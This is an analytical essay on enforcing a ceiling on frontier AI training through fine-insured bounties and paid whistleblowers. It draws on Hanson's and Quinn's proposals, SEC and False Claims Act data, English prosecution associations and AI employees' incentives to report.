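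California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he brought one claim under the state's general unfair competition law and another for public nuisance. The narrow definition of a critical incident may help explain why he turned to older laws. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The order and the loss of profits could matter much more than the penalties, which would total about $400,000 if the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI has reported as one violation by each of its two named entities.

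No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says it has cooperated with the state and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the aim as a halt to further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that there is a 25% chance AI's future goes "really, really badly". If the groups won, a judge could impose something like a hard limit without new legislation, but would have to define what the companies must not train and find out whether they were training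 it.

Bonta's experience suggests how difficult that would be. He opened his investigation after OpenAI had disclosed the attack and published reports about it, and he had the power to demand documents. Even so, his office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

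## How would a bounty scheme work?

A bounty scheme would pay people whose evidence led to a proven breach, whereas California's attorney general could only ask people with information about OpenAI to come forward. The most ambitious version is the fine-insured bounty. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed it for ordinary crime, and Andrew Quinn, who writes the Extinction Bounties website, adapted it to AI.

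### Hanson's general scheme

Hanson set out the idea in January 2018 in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. The state would still decide what counts as a crime, whether the accused is guilty and how hard to pursue each kind of offence. Private parties would do nearly everything else. He mainly objects that police and prosecutors can quietly ignore offences, including their colleagues'. Competing enforcers would find this harder because any of them could earn money by exposing another.

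Everyone would have to carry insurance against legal penalties, with cover of at least a few million dollars. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, and the insurer would guarantee payment. The exception would be going without insurance, which courts would punish severely by other means. Private bounty hunters would gather evidence at their own expense, take the case to court and collect a bounty only if they won a conviction. They would have to pay for any harm they caused.

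The insurer acts more like a guarantor than an ordinary motor insurer. Hanson calls it a "voucher" in Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?*. The voucher pays the fine if the offender doesn't, then punishes the offender on terms they agreed in advance. A client could get a lower premium by accepting prison if caught, or by letting the insurer read their emails. Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, suggest requiring enough cover for about 99% of fines and allowing an insurer to drop a client only at a known renewal date.

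### Why the fine and the bounty differ

Hanson would have the state set a fine and a bounty for each crime. The size of the fine determines how much an insurer and its client spend to prevent the offence, and the size of the bounty determines how much hunters spend to catch offenders. A very harmful crime that is easy to detect calls for a large fine and a small bounty. The bounty could also start low and rise with the time since the offence, so that the state doesn't overpay for easy cases.

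*Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, a follow-up post from 2019, sets the fine at the harm done by one more offence, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. Suppose a breach does $100 million of harm, hunters catch half of all offenders and enforcement costs $10 million a case. The fine would be 100/0.5 + 10, or $210 million, and an offender would pay $105 million on average. If hunters caught 90% of offenders, the fine could fall to about $121 million.

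Hanson expects the fine to be larger than the bounty. If anyone can become a hunter, more will join until the average hunter spends about as much on a case as the bounty brings in. The bounty is therefore roughly what the pursuit costs society, and a fine that covers both the harm and the pursuit has to be higher. He wants the gap to be large, because a small one would mean that most of the damage came from pursuing the offence, and legalising the act might then be better. But with a large gap, the hunter and the insurer could both gain by settling in secret. A bounty larger than the fine would be worse, since two friends could commit an offence, report each other and share the profit.

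A fine based on harm works like a price. If a forbidden model would bring a developer $500 million and the state estimated the harm at $100 million, the developer would break the rule and pay the fine, and by Hanson's formula that would be the right outcome. People who want a hard limit want to prevent breaches even when the gain exceeds the estimated harm, so they need either a very high estimate of the harm or a fine based on what the developer stands to gain.

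### Quinn's version for AI

Quinn's first essay on the subject is *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, which he labelled a "hare-brained scheme". He has dated it to 2022, but according to the site's history it appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2023, under the name Virtual Instinct. In its hypothetical example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever reported them. Someone who turned in a team of fifty would collect $50,000. Quinn calls the size of the fine arbitrary and would prefer a much higher one.

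He drafted a longer report in 2025 with an AI research tool. On Extinction Bounties, he currently marks the main pages on AI and insurers as under construction and the page on the size of fines as an early version. The idea may still be sound, but these are sketches, and lawyers have not tested the details as they would those of a bill.

Quinn's scheme is much narrower than Hanson's, which he thinks would be too powerful for everyday life, where people want some discretion and the occasional warning. Quinn's would cover only listed kinds of research that could cause human extinction, such as training a new frontier model. The fines would fall largely on individuals, at a million dollars or more each, though in one of his examples a laboratory faces a $50 million fine. Anyone in the world could claim the bounty by supplying evidence that led to a conviction, and the first person to expose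 a breach would receive all of it. Professional bounty hunters would probably buy tips from people who didn't want to run a case themselves.

The informant's share of the fine is less clear. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* puts it at "close to 100% of the fine", while Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a $10 million bounty from a $50 million fine. The difference matters most when offenders report themselves.

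Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* tells the story of a small-time drug dealer who learns that the police will soon pay $100,000 for every person convicted. He and his two runners submit their own records. The court convicts 17 other people, which earns the three of them $1.7 million, and their own fines come back to them as bounties. The dealer's share is $800,000.

Quinn calls it a feature that offenders can collect bounties for reporting themselves, because it gives members of a criminal group one more reason to betray it. For a hard limit on AI, it looks like a serious flaw. The manager of a forbidden training run has the best records, so if the bounty equalled the fine, he could finish the model, report himself and recover the whole fine. With a bounty of 20%, he would still lose 80% of the fine. Hanson's version handles this better, because offenders who turn themselves in quickly still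 pay a reduced fine and nobody gets a bounty.

### One claim, from tip to payment

Suppose Congress sets a training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty. The developer from the earlier examples starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips and passes the ceiling on the twelfth day. On the twentieth day, an engineer with access to the job logs adds up the operations and realises that the run is over the ceiling.

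She copies the logs and deposits an encrypted version with an escrow company, which records the date. The date matters because only the first claimant gets paid. (The dealer in Quinn's story makes the same kind of deposit, and the company releases the evidence to the police on a fixed day.)

She can then bring the case herself or sell the evidence. As in the earlier example, her claim is worth $9 million on average, and reporting would cost her $3 million in future earnings. If lawyers and expert witnesses cost $1.5 million, a professional hunter could pay her up to $7.5 million without expecting a loss. They might agree on $5 million, which she would keep even if the case failed. The hunter would then lose $6.5 million, so he has a strong reason to check her logs before buying.

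The hunter files the case and a tribunal hears it. The developer argues that the logs describe several legal runs, and the hunter's experts use the saved weights to show that the logs describe a single run. If the tribunal convicts, the insurer pays the $50 million. The hunter receives $10 million, and in Hanson's version the rest helps compensate victims and fund the system. The insurer may then require the developer to repay the money, install stricter monitoring or find another insurer.

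This assumes that the hunter can obtain the saved weights. Hanson admits that he doesn't know how to handle privacy and ownership of evidence, and suggests that hunters might get extra search powers. This is a large gap in a scheme to enforce a training ceiling, because the developer owns nearly all the evidence.

He is also undecided about which hunter should go first when several have evidence. It could be the first to file, the winner of an auction, or the first whose case is likely to succeed according to a betting market. Paying the first to file would encourage quick reports, which is useful when a run lasts only 116 days, but hunters may file before their evidence is good enough. Under any of these rules, a hunter who hears about a planned run earns nothing by stopping it and might wait for the twelfth day, unless planning the run is already an offence.

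### How likely is a leak?

Quinn's main reason for expecting bounties to work is that large projects involve many people, any of whom might claim. Let *p* now stand for one person's chance of exposing the project while it lasts, and *n* for the number of people who could. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

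If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 3% each, it is about 95%. Quinn's 2025 report misprints the general formula for this calculation.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | How they decide | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Independently | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | Independently | 95% |
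| 10 | 3% | Independently | 26% |
| 100 | 3% on average | Partly alike | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | All alike | 3% |

The high figures depend on how many people know enough to report a breach. A developer could hide the total number of operations from most of its staff, so that a hundred people worked on the model but only ten knew it was illegal. If each of those ten had a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of a leak would fall to about 26%.

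Assuming that staff decide independently also makes a leak look more likely than it is. Colleagues hear the same explanation from the company's lawyers, hold the same kind of shares and often agree about whether the work is dangerous. If they all made the same decision, a hundred people would be no more likely to leak than one, and the chance would stay at 3%. The "partly alike" row is a case in between. It assumes a 50% chance that the staff trust their managers and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting, and a 50% chance that they have doubts and each has a 5.9% chance. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 3%, but the chance of a leak is about 55%, compared with 95% if they decided independently.

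A bounty for the first claimant could encourage employees to report. An employee who suspects that a colleague is about to report has a reason to do so first, so one person's doubts might start a race to report. Quinn compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by betraying the group whatever the others do. The comparison goes too far because it leaves out loyalty and the harm of losing a career.

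A leak also has to lead to a conviction. If there is a 63% chance that somebody reports and a 70% chance that the report results in proof, the detection probability is about 44%. That is just above the 42% needed for a $1.2 billion fine to deter a developer with $500 million to gain. If only ten people know and each has a 3% chance of reporting, detection falls to about 18%, and the fine would have to exceed $2.7 billion. Quinn's 1% and 3% are illustrative, and nobody knows the true figures for an AI developer.

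### Setting the fine

Hanson's formula produces enormous fines if the harm is human extinction. In Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, Quinn values a life at $10 million, near the middle of the roughly $7 million to $14 million range that American agencies use. He multiplies this by 8.2 billion people and by the chance that the research kills everyone. A one-in-a-million chance gives a fine of $82 billion, about twice the hypothetical developer's yearly turnover, and a one-in-a-thousand chance gives $82 trillion. These figures leave out future generations and assume that every breach is detected. If only half of breaches were detected, the formula would double the fines.

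The size of the fine depends almost entirely on the estimate of risk. Valuing a life at $14 million instead of $7 million doubles the fine, but raising the risk from one in a million to one in ten multiplies it by 100,000. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by about that much, so a court could justify nearly any fine.

Quinn accepts that almost nobody could pay these sums and proposes much smaller fines, of perhaps $1 million a person. He argues that people enter frontier research deliberately, after years of preparation, and that anyone good enough to do it has other well-paid options. This is closer to Becker's reasoning than to Hanson's, because it compares the penalty with what the offender gains. If a forbidden project paid a researcher $500,000 a year more than a lawful job, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would exceed the extra pay if the chance of conviction that year was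 above 50%.

An employer can weaken the deterrent by paying its employees' fines. For a project with a hundred researchers, that would cost $100 million, so a developer with $500 million to gain would go ahead even if conviction were certain. The law could forbid such payments, but a generous bonus two years later would be hard to challenge.

Quinn proposes repeated fines to deter offenders who try to absorb the cost. A hunter would accuse people of working on a forbidden model on a particular day or over a longer period, and could file again if they continued. In the extreme case, each person would owe $1 million a day. Together, a hundred researchers would owe $500 million after five days and $11.6 billion after 116. Because job logs cover every day of a run, a hunter could prove the whole amount with one good set.

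I expect the daily fine to matter mostly as a threat before a project starts, since an authority with enough evidence to fine a project every day could probably order it to stop. If the bounty also grows with the number of days, a hunter earns more by letting the forbidden run continue, and only the fear that a rival will file first gives him a reason to hurry.

### Offenders who cannot pay

A researcher with $400,000 in savings would lose no more from a fine of $11.6 million than from one of $400,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces it to a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell, who discussed compulsory insurance and prison as possible remedies.

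Hanson relies on insurance, while Quinn relies more on prison. Under the scheme in Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, an offender would first lose everything the court could seize and then go to jail for the rest of the debt, perhaps paying some of it off by working remotely from prison. Quinn hasn't decided whether insurance should be compulsory. Insuring the whole population seems excessive when very few people will ever come near this kind of research, and he expects cautious engineers to buy cover anyway. He is probably right about cautious engineers, but someone who plans to break the limit and has few assets would have little reason to buy it.

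The threat of prison may deter offenders, but the informant still has to be paid, and in Quinn's scheme the offender pays her directly. If a court fines a start-up $50 million and it has $2 million left, an engineer who was promised $10 million gets $2 million at most, which is less than the $3 million she gave up. She would have to judge her employer's finances before deciding whether to report it. In Hanson's slides, the state pays the bounty, so the informant gets her money whether or not the state recovers the fine. An AI scheme should do the same, even though taxpayers would sometimes bear the loss.

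### Would anyone insure a deliberate breach?

Insurance works best when the client doesn't control the insured event. As Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* explains, an insurer can cover a $1,000 fine for $10 a year only if fewer than 1% of its customers offend. At the same rate, a developer would pay $500,000 a year to insure against a $50 million fine. But developers hardly ever cross a training ceiling by accident, and one that had already decided to cross it could buy the policy for far less than the fine.

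Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers wouldn't knowingly cover criminals. They would protect honest clients against false accusations and rare accidents, and would charge risky clients more or drop them. This leaves open who pays when an insured client has broken the limit on purpose. Ordinary liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. If AI policies did the same, the guarantee of payment would fail in the cases that a hard limit is meant to prevent.

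Hanson's guarantor avoids this problem by paying the court first and settling with the client afterwards. It would presumably want security for that promise. Large insurers routinely guarantee sums like $50 million, but I doubt that any would guarantee $50 billion, which would exceed the developer's annual turnover.

Similar doubts arise about liability for AI disasters. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil says that no plausible insurance policy could cover the damages if an AI killed a million people. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) likewise argues that traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks of frontier AI, and proposes catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk to investors. But both are about paying for disasters. With a fixed fine for breaking a rule, the insurer knows its maximum loss in advance,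 and the policy can pay out before any disaster happens. Insurance is therefore plausible for moderate fines. A big developer could probably pay these from its own funds, so insurance would be most useful to individuals and small companies.

Insurers might also help by watching their clients. Quinn's first essay suggests that someone with a history of buying AI chips would pay a higher premium, as drivers do after running red lights. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* adds live monitoring and compulsory logging. Clients who shared their records would pay less. Those who refused would increasingly be people with something to hide, so their premiums would rise. A frontier developer's insurer would want to see job logs and saved weights, and could demand them by contract without a new law.

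There are encouraging precedents for relying on insurers. Quinn credits aviation insurers with pushing airlines towards flight recorders and weather radar. LawAI cites Philadelphia, where fire insurers encouraged brick building and better firefighting equipment as the city grew tenfold in the 1700s. But these insurers had many fires and flights to learn from. There are only a few frontier developers, and no court has convicted one of breaking a training ceiling, so an insurer would have to guess at the premium. LawAI favours a larger role for insurers but agrees with two sceptics, Schwarcz and Wolff, that a lot would have to go right first.

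Once it has sold a policy, an insurer may also prefer to keep quiet about breaches or avoid looking for them, because it will have to pay the fine as soon as anyone proves one. A reader raised this objection under Hanson's post, noting that companies already destroy documents on a schedule for similar reasons. In Quinn's own story about an agricultural company, the insurer collects evidence of dangerous work and doesn't report it, and its staff are later rumoured to have sold the evidence to the company's founder.

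A law could require insurers to preserve what they find and report breaches, with a lower fine if they do so promptly. It would also have to specify when insurers can drop a client. Quinn expects hunters to take notice when an insurer does this, but an insurer that can leave as soon as it becomes suspicious no longer guarantees anything. Hanson's rule that it must stay until the renewal date protects the guarantee but delays the warning to hunters.

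### Paying a share of the penalty

In a milder design, an informant gives evidence to an authority, which investigates and punishes the offender, then pays the informant part of the penalty. This design has no compulsory insurance or private prosecutors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines in financial fraud cases. The federation wants a similar programme for scientific fraud.

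| | Hanson's scheme | Quinn's scheme | Share of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the case | Private hunters | Private hunters, often using bought tips | The authority |
| Informant's payment | Well below the fine | 20% of the fine in one example, nearly all of it elsewhere | 10–30% at the securities regulator |
| Who pays the informant | The state | The offender or its insurer | The authority |
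| Insurance | Compulsory | Undecided | Not required |

The milder design works well when the offender is rich and the fine is large. If a frontier developer paid a fine of $1.2 billion, an informant's share would be $120 million to $360 million without any help from an insurer. Under a law with a maximum fine of $1 million, such as California's, the same percentages would give her $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the $3 million she would lose. A legislature that wants informants would therefore have to raise the fine before deciding what percentage they receive.

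Its other advantage is that an informant doesn't have to prove everything herself. An engineer who knows about a forbidden run but can't copy the logs has little to sell to a private hunter. An authority with the legal power to demand records could use her tip to find the logs.

On the other hand, the informant depends on the authority to act. The Commerce Department spent more than two years on Megaspeed before listing it, and an informant in a case like that would have waited the whole time without knowing whether she would be paid. Hanson's hunters could go straight to court. A scheme could combine the two by letting the authority take the case first and allowing the informant to bring it herself if the authority hadn't acted within, say, sixty days. If she had reported a 116-day training run at its start, the run would be only about half finished by then.

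Several bills pending in Congress take a more modest approach and would protect AI employees from retaliation. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object that the bills cover only people the company pays, which leaves out unpaid academics and other outside testers. They note that the securities regulator has rewarded outsiders for years. In Extinction Bounties' *Next Steps*, Quinn proposes trying fine-insured bounties in lower-stakes fields before AI, perhaps in a single state.

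## Do paid informants uncover wrongdoing in other fields?

American authorities already pay informants in several fields with lower stakes than AI, and private associations in England did so more than two centuries ago. Paying informants can bring in more tips, help prove more breaches, or reduce the number of breaches. Supporters of a hard limit care most about reducing breaches, which is the hardest of these effects to measure.

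Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and the authorities prove 10% of them. A reward scheme then doubles that share to 20%, and fear of being caught halves the number of frauds. The authorities still prove ten cases a year, although the scheme prevents fifty frauds a year. If the scheme had deterred nobody, they would have proved twenty cases and it would have looked more successful. The number of proven cases is therefore a poor guide to deterrence, and the number of tips is even worse.

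### How the securities regulator pays

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known programme. A 2010 law requires it to reward people whose information leads to a penalty. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions. An informant must come forward voluntarily, before officials ask her about the matter, with information from her own knowledge or analysis. The information must lead to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The reward is 10–30% of the money the SEC actually collects, shared between the informants if a case has several.

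If a legislature copied the programme for AI and kept the $1 million minimum, an informant who exposed a single violation could never qualify, because California's maximum fine is too low.

When the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes it will pay the full 30%. For bigger cases, it weighs how important the information was and how much the informant helped. It pays less to people who delayed without good reason or took part in the wrongdoing, and in fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for participation. Both rules would help Quinn's scheme, because hunters would gain less by waiting for the fine to grow, and guilty managers would gain less by reporting themselves.

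The SEC pays informants from a fund built up from offenders' penalties, which held about $319 million in September 2025. An informant's award therefore doesn't have to come directly from her employer's payment, but it is still a percentage of what the SEC collects in her case. In one 2025 case, an informant explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected anything.

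| Fiscal year, ending in September | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards | Average per person | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million | 348 |

The 2024 award figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), which also lists the enforcement actions. In 2025 and 2026, the average award was less than the $3 million that the engineer in the earlier examples would give up by reporting her employer. A few large awards probably raise the average, so most recipients likely received less.

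Dividing the SEC's 47 awards by its 24,980 tips gives about one in 530, but this is not the success rate of tips. The awards in any year mostly go to people who reported in earlier years, because the SEC has to win the case and collect the money first. Two individuals also inflated the count of tips, sending more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without them, the SEC received just under 11,000 tips in 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025, a rise of more than a third that is barely visible in the totals.

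In fiscal 2025 the SEC rewarded 48 people who claimed payment after a successful case and turned down 275, so roughly one claimant in seven was paid. Many of the others had sent information that never reached the investigators or that the investigators didn't use. The SEC also barred five people from the programme for repeatedly filing frivolous claims.

### More tips, fewer cases

SEC enforcement fell while tips increased. The agency brought 784 actions in fiscal 2023 and 348 in 2026, a drop of 56%. The National Law Review describes the decline as a deliberate choice by the agency's new leadership, which says it wants to concentrate on serious fraud, so the figures don't show that paying informants fails. But they do show that an authority can have plenty of tips and still decide to bring fewer cases. In an AI scheme, officials' willingness to act on a tip may matter as much as the size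 of the reward.

Only 30 to 50 people sift the SEC's tips, according to an estimate cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Even without the two prolific senders, the 2025 total is 300 to 500 tips per person. The load may grow, since whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

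The programme has nevertheless contributed to many proven cases. Beri and Baker credit it with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Each award means the SEC judged that someone's information helped win a case. In one 2025 example, an informant received about $2 million for a tip that led the SEC to investigate a suspected investment fraud that was still going on.

The awards don't show how many of these people would have reported without payment, or how many frauds companies decided not to commit because an employee might report them. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the agency has become stingier despite the rebound in payments. Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in larger awards, but a low-paying year could discourage future informants even if every individual decision was fair.

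### Letting the informant sue

The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, gives informants more power by letting them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

Suppose a nurse discovers that a hospital has billed the government $10 million for treatment it never gave. She files a lawsuit, which the court at first keeps secret from the hospital. The government has at least sixty days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, and courts often extend this period. If the government declines, she can continue alone. Beri and Baker give the informant's share as 15–25%, so if the government recovered the $10 million, she would receive $1.5 million to $2.5 million. This arrangement is close to the combined design in the previous section.

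Economists have also used the law to test whether rewards matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed them more often than auditors or the SEC. They were especially important in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and informants can therefore often sue for a share of the money recovered. That fits the idea that rewards work, although health care also differs from other industries in many ways.

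*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) has a stronger design. It uses appeal court decisions that increased the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act to compare similar informants with better and worse prospects of payment. Better prospects led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen. This is evidence that the stronger incentive exposed more breaches as well as producing more tips, but the study does not measure how much fraud companies later committed.

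### Who informs, and why

Beri and Baker studied what moves people to report wrongdoing, so that governments could design a whistleblower office for AI. They randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the wrongdoing. Where the sources were unclear, they give a range. The lower figure assumes none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the higher figure assumes all of them did.

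The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at a large organisation. At least 90% of the sample were insiders, and roughly four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of the sample understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, though not necessarily its details. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in it.

Half of them first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment, and employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%. Four people are known to have received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

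| Apparent motive | Cases out of 30 | Cases where the sources were unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 9 |
| Financial, of any kind | 8 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 3 |
| Social standing | 1 | 10 |

Most people had more than one motive. Eight (27%) had a financial motive. Some of them hoped for a reward from outside, while others expected one from their own employer, as an auditor might for finding a fraud. Money may have been the only motive for just one person, Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

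Only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so the 27% doesn't show that rewards are unimportant. We can learn little from this sample about what the other 26 would have done for $5 million. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and recommend rewards. They suggest paying AI informants a larger share than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the fines are big enough to make that unnecessary.

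The figure for moral motives also can't separate people who report from people who stay silent, because Beri and Baker did not classify a single case as lacking a moral motive. They tried to discount flattering accounts by comparing several sources, and their result agrees with interviews by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) with 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who most often cited integrity, justice and altruism. Those whistleblowers had sued under the False Claims Act and could expect a share of any money recovered, so a large reward and a moral motive can coexist.

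The biggest difficulty is that the lists contain only people who succeeded in exposing something. Suppose 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing, 870 of them object to it morally, and 30 report it. If 26 of the 30 object morally, that is about 87%, the same share as among all 1,000, so moral objection doesn't explain who reports. To find out what does, researchers would need to know about the 970 who kept quiet and the people whose tips led nowhere. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent but found too little to publish.

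The lists also favour famous cases. A fifth of the sample came from intelligence agencies, and only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because an anonymous source makes a less memorable story. The same bias may make retaliation look more common than it is, since journalists are more likely to write about an engineer who lost her job than about one who reported a problem and went back to work.

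The sample is also small, at thirty cases. Even for the lists that Beri and Baker sampled, a 95% interval around the 27% of cases with a financial motive runs from about 14% to 44%.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because a researcher can offer a reward to one group and not to another. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 paper by Niklas Wallmeier for experimental evidence that rewards make people more likely to report. They describe the evidence he presents on whether payment weakens moral motives as conflicting. But people in experiments usually risk a small payment rather than a career, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

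### Rewards open to anyone

New York City pays people who report illegally idling trucks a share of the fine. Anyone on the pavement can film a truck with its engine running, and the video provides most of the proof. The scheme shows how easily rewards can work when outsiders can see a breach, but it is a poor guide to finding breaches inside a data centre, where outsiders can't see them.

England's prosecution associations dealt with crimes that were harder to prove. Before the country had a professional police force, victims of crime usually had to prosecute offenders at their own expense. Many could not afford to, or settled privately with the thief. From the mid-eighteenth century, property owners formed local associations to share the cost. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (Koyama, 2012) identifies 534 by name, and one estimate puts the total at up to 4,000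 between 1750 and 1850.

Members paid a subscription, and the association helped with their legal costs and advertised rewards in newspapers and on handbills. It typically paid a reward only if the information led to a conviction. When somebody stole a horse at Stoke Golding in August 1832, the owner and the local association each offered five guineas, together worth about 115 days' summer wages for a farm labourer. A thief who informed on his accomplices could claim the whole amount, and the advertisement promised to help him get a free pardon.

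Associations also tried to prevent private settlements. The Tanworth association expelled members who made a deal with the accused, and made them repay its costs if they refused to give evidence. These rules protected the public benefit of a conviction, which a theft victim might have given up to get his horse back.

The associations did obtain convictions. One in Staffordshire advertised that it had spent £230 on prosecutions over four years and secured six convictions, or about £38 each. National income per person was around £24 a year in 1801. Koyama doesn't estimate how many of these offenders would have escaped without the rewards, and the evidence on deterrence consists mainly of individual cases.

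The association at Barnet, north of London, is the most encouraging example. It advertised rewards, then added a patrol covering a circuit of eight or nine miles. Its prosecutions fell from 22 in its first year to two by 1828. People at the time took this as a sign that crime had fallen, and they may well have been right. But the patrol could also have driven thieves into neighbouring parishes, a possibility that a parliamentary committee raised with the association's secretary. Even if crime did fall, the patrol may have contributed more than the rewards.

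Hammersmith's association was less successful. In 1811 it complained of almost nightly thefts and robberies, and admitted that neither printed offers of rewards nor an extra watchman had had much effect. It hired a force of 15 special constables, mostly unemployed labourers, but members became reluctant to pay once robberies declined. The force was down to eight men by 1815. The association dissolved in 1818, and attempts to revive it failed. By deterring robberies, the force had made its funding look unnecessary. A government could face the same problem with AI if several years passed without a known breach.

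After London got a professional police force in 1829 and the rest of the country followed, the associations gradually lost their purpose, but some in rural areas worked alongside the police for decades.

### Applying this to a training ceiling

Rewards for reporting fraud have advantages that an AI scheme would have to create. An accountant can check what her employer did against written rules and earlier court decisions, while an engineer would need a published limit to make a similar check. Fraud also tends to leave records, such as invoices and accounts, in more than one organisation's files, unlike a training run in a developer's own data centre.

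There is also less money to share. When a hospital defrauds the government, a successful case recovers public money, and the informant's share can come out of that. A forbidden training run takes no public money, so the reward has to come from the fine unless the law also confiscates the developer's gains.

Speed is a more serious difference. Among the ongoing cases with a known end date in Beri and Baker's sample, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it. A report of fraud after eight months may still be useful, because investigators can stop the losses and recover money, but a developer could finish a 116-day training run in less than half that time.

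There are also few frontier developers, so an AI office might wait years for its first successful case. Potential informants at a bank can look up what the SEC paid other people last year, but the first engineer to report a forbidden training run would have no such record to consult. That is a reason to fix the bounty in advance rather than leave it to an official's judgment. Beri and Baker also recommend an advisory service that could tell her whether what she had seen was probably a breach.

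Outsiders can probably contribute more to enforcement in finance than in AI. The SEC found that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders, so more than a third were outsiders. Outsiders can study published accounts and market prices, and the SEC accepts a person's own analysis as original information. AI developers don't publish their job logs, so a scheme to enforce a training ceiling would depend much more on their employees.

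## Would people inside AI companies report a breach?

A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 showed much of what an AI employee must weigh before speaking up. That May, news broke that the company was pressing departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. As Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the promise ruled out even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in shares.

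OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and said it would not enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

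A hard limit would address the second complaint. If the law capped training at 10²⁵ FLOP, an engineer whose job logs added up to 10²⁶ FLOP would be reporting an offence rather than a worry. The limit would not address the first complaint or the money.

### What an informant stands to lose

Many leading AI laboratories give staff much of their pay in shares, which employees of a private company usually can't sell freely. Staff often have to wait for a sale that the company organises. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives employers unusual leverage, because an employee who falls out with the company may lose years of past earnings as well as her job.

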